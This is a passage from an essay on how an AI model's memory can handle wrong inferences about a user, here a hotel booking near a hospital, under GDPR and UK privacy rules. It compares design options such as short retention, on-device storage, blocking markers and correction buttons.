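Leaving out the illness may not be enough if other details could reveal it. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their private interests. Under that law, an ethics commission published most of the details online, including the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that publishing data which could indirectly reveal such information counts as processing special-category data. It relied partly on the GDPR's definition of health data, so the ruling very likely covers clues to someone's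 health too.

An entry such as "always stays beside the cancer hospital" could therefore be special-category data. But many people stay near hospitals for other reasons, and the ruling sets no threshold for how likely the deduction must be. The UK approach is narrower. According to Stevens & Bolton's *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection*, whether an inference counts as special-category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately.

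These rules make it harder to keep several explanations for the same behaviour. To store "20% likely that a relative is in hospital", the assistant has to deliberately infer something about someone's health. Like the privacy defaults in Claude and Gemini, the law might therefore block the true explanation and leave the luxury entry in place. The assistant could avoid most of this problem by storing a vaguer explanation, such as "needs to be near something on this street".

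The Court suggested a similar approach in the Lithuanian case, where it thought a public declaration could mention a spouse or partner without naming them. Storing a name in an assistant's memory is less intrusive because the memory is not public, but the assistant doesn't need the mother's name or diagnosis either.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would add an exception for special-category data that remains in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. As proposed, the exception would probably not cover the hospital entry, because an assistant would store that entry deliberately, for later use.

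### Keeping enough to correct a mistake

To correct the luxury entry well, the assistant needs the booking it was inferred from, a record that the inference was wrong, and ideally the user's real reason for the stay. The privacy principles of data minimisation and erasure favour keeping none of these.

Privacy rules conflict only partly with keeping a record of mistaken inferences. The GDPR requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. The Cayman Islands Ombudsman argues that keeping a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis can be part of keeping adequate records, because it may help whoever treats the patient later. The ICO's checklist also allows records of mistakes if the organisation clearly marks them as mistakes, and recommends keeping a note of any challenge to accuracy. But a hospital has a much better reason than a travel assistant to keep a long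 history.

Companies also can't guarantee that they will be able to delete the data they store. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. If a company never stored the user's reason for visiting the hospital, it would have no record of that reason to preserve under such an order.

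The assistant could keep the evidence for a short time, deleting the booking after a few months. But many users notice a mistake late, if at all. Suppose a user has a one in ten chance each month of noticing the luxury entry. The chance of noticing it is 27% within three months and 72% within a year. If the assistant has already deleted the booking by then, the user can't see what the entry was based on.

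The assistant could avoid this by giving an inferred entry the same lifetime as its evidence, so that the luxury entry expires with the booking. *Nowak* offers some support for linking the two, because the Court thought that an exam board would generally have no need to keep identifiable scripts once nobody could challenge the result. By analogy, an assistant has a reason to keep the booking while it still uses a conclusion drawn from it. The drawback is that correct guesses expire too, and the assistant has to learn them again.

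If the assistant's memory were stored on the user's device, the company would hold no permanent record of the mother's illness. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the device still has to send the relevant entries with each request, so the company processes them even if it doesn't keep them. The user could lose the memory along with the phone, and would need some way to share it between devices. Anyone who can unlock a family tablet might read it. The company would also find it harder to discover that its system was making the same mistake for thousands of people.

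After the user rejects the luxury entry, the assistant could block the guess without repeating it by deleting the entry and storing "ask before assuming anything about hotel budgets". Companies already do something similar in marketing when they keep an address on a do-not-contact list. The marker leaves out luxury and the hospital, but it is broad, so if the user developed a taste for expensive hotels, the assistant would have to ask before it could learn this.

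A narrower marker could store a hash of the entry, a code computed from the text that is hard to reverse. An ordinary hash matches only identical text, so "enjoys upscale hotels" would get past a block on "prefers luxury travel". It also hides short statements poorly, because anyone who can see the hash could compute hashes for likely sentences, such as "the user's mother is ill", and look for a match. For sensitive subjects, even a broad marker reveals something, as with Gemini's record that Ellis had changed something about cats, and an instruction such as "Do not mention the hospital" reveals most of what the user wanted to hide.

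When the user rejects an entry, the assistant could stop using it at once without asking why. This protects the mother best, since the user never has to mention her. It also resembles a right under the UK's version of the GDPR. According to Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Right of rectification policy and procedure*, people can ask an organisation to restrict its use of data while it checks a challenge to the data's accuracy.

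But the assistant then can't distinguish an entry that was false from one that was out of date or just unwelcome. It could offer three buttons, "never true", "no longer true" and "don't use this", and revise the entry according to the user's choice without asking about their life. That would also suit the participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues, who wanted different controls for different problems. However, the assistant would still have no explanation for the expensive booking and may invent another.

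| Method | What the company still holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Recent evidence and the entries based on it | Users notice too late, or correct guesses expire |
| Storage on the device | Nothing permanent | Lost or shared devices, and errors that are harder to study |
| Blocking marker | A subject to avoid or ask about | It blocks too much or too little, and can reveal the subject |
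| No reason required | Which button the user pressed | The assistant may replace one wrong guess with another |

The luxury entry needs only some of these. The assistant could delete it when the user presses "never true", keep a marker to ask about hotel budgets, and let the booking expire on its usual schedule. If keeping the marker is a mistake, the assistant asks one extra question.

The mother's illness is a harder case, because the assistant needs to know when the user no longer needs hotels near the hospital. It could store "wants hotels on this street" with a date a few months away, and on that date ask, "Do you still want hotels on this street?" The user can answer yes or no without explaining. If their mother has died, the question will still hurt, though less than one that mentions her.
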